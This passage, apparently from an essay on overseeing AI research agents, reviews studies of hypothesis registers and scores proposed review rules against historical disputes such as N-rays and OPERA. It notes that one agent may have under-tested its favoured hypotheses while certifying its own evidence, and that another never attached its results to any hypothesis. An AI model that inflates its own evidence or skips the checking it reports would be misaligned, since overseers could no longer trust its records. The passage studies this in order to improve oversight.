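Several teams have built tools that make an AI researcher register its hypotheses and evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes one tried on problems in materials science. The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a written reason, and can change the probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a calculation, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software accepts the verdict "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. Nobody can delete an entry, and a hypothesis that the agent can't test further becomes "dormant", again with a reason, which is close to recording it as unexplained.

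An agent without the register, using the same model, spent 83% of its reasoning steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. With the register, the agent usually followed new evidence with an update. The comparison is a little unfair, because changing a probability in the register counts as an update and the other agent had no probabilities to change.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also found that every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as "supported". They say this could mean either that the agent gave high ratings only to hypotheses that deserved them or that it didn't test its favourites severely enough.

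Some evidence supports the first reading. The agent gave new hypotheses an average starting probability of 0.35, refinements of earlier ones 0.70, and combinations of earlier ones 0.81, and it had already gathered evidence on those earlier hypotheses. But it also certified that evidence itself, so one mistake could have affected every combination built on it. Perfect records are also a little suspicious. If ten unrelated hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about one time in nine. An overseer could learn more by picking some highly rated hypotheses at random and having someone else design the tests.

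There is some evidence that a register can help agents revise their beliefs. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted how often an agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. On problems about altered physical laws, a simple agent did this in 15.7% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for an agent using their system.

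But besides keeping records, Yu and colleagues' system rechecks every hypothesis after each experiment, proposes four candidates at a time and makes the agent review all the evidence before its final answer. When they removed the belief updates, accuracy on the physics problems fell from 60.9% to 57.7%. When they also removed the final review and the choice among candidates, it fell to 47.8%. They didn't test a register that the agent could fill in and then ignore.

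*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a simulated world where agents first learned a false theory. When one version of the software made agents list rival explanations with predicted outcomes, the number of episodes in which an agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5. But agents made only about 0.25 more discoveries per episode, out of 18 possible, and the true gain could have been zero. With the basic software and no hints, agents rejected the false theory in nearly half of the episodes and never worked out what should replace it. An agent that gives up a bad explanation for an anomaly may likewise not know the real cause.

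Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in agents' success to the software around the model, and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. They compared two general-purpose designs and didn't test a register, so their result doesn't rule out that one would help. However, *Where Reliability Lives* reports better results after the researchers removed the channel that carried the agents' beliefs.

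On this evidence, records alone probably don't produce much revision, but they help the overseer see when revision hasn't happened. In one of Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, which anyone who opened the register could have noticed in seconds.

### The old cases can't validate the rules

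The table below applies the first five rules to six explanations from the historical cases, using results that people had, or could have got, at the date shown. "For" and "against" refer to the explanation in the first column.

| Explanation | Predictions first | Baseline | Known inputs | Size and direction | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays, 1904: doubters have insensitive eyes (false) | Against: anyone should have seen the rays with a Nernst lamp | Against: removing the prism changed nothing | Against: believers couldn't tell when a hand blocked the rays | No answer: nobody knew how sensitive an eye had to be | Against: a heat detector registered nothing |
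| Polywater, mid-1969: impurities cause it (true) | No answer: nobody had a clean sample to test | For: acetone thickened in the tubes too | Against: no known spectrum matched | Against: American tests found only traces | For: outsiders found fats in Soviet samples |
| Solar neutrinos, 1978: the tank loses argon (false) | Against: argon formed inside the fluid came out | No answer: nobody can switch off the sun | Against: the 500 added atoms came out as expected | Against: losses were about 6%, not two thirds | No answer: there was no second detector |
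| OPERA, autumn 2011: the timing is wrong (true) | No answer: nobody had named a fault | No answer: light can't cross the rock | For: a test pulse would have revealed the fibre's delay | No answer: nobody had named a fault | For: muon times had shifted in 2008 |
| Ozone, mid-1984: the satellite is wrong (false) | No answer: the next spring was months away | Against: the low readings came from one region and season | For: the program couldn't handle very low totals | No answer: nobody had named a fault | For: the South Pole station looked normal |
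| Horizon, 2012: the subpostmaster reversed a payment (false) | Against: his recorded keystrokes didn't include it | No answer: nobody could rerun the payment | For: most test payments would have gone through | No answer: a bug could leave the same £76.09 | Against: the audit record cleared him |

By this count, the rules give the right answer in 14 of the 30 cells, the wrong answer in five and no answer in 11. An independent check does best, with four right and one wrong, and known inputs do worst, with three right and three wrong.

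These scores are not evidence that the rules work, because the rules come from these same cases and are bound to fit them. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each dispute ended and can choose the date and the test to suit the outcome. For example, dating OPERA's row six months later would change at least one "no answer" to "for".

A fresh test of the rules would need discrepancies that nobody used to write them. Researchers could collect software changes and plant known faults in the code, in the tests, in both or in neither. Agents would explain the resulting failures, and overseers would decide whether to accept each change. A random half of the overseers would use the nine rules, and the rest would work as they normally do, with the same amount of time. Before starting, the researchers would write down their scoring method and what result would count as failure.

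The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as false dismissals, because rules that merely made people distrust agents would reduce false dismissals but increase false alarms. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in false dismissals from 30% to 15%, they would need about 120 faulty changes in each group, and more if each overseer judged several. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so they should repeat the test on real failures whose causes engineers establish later.
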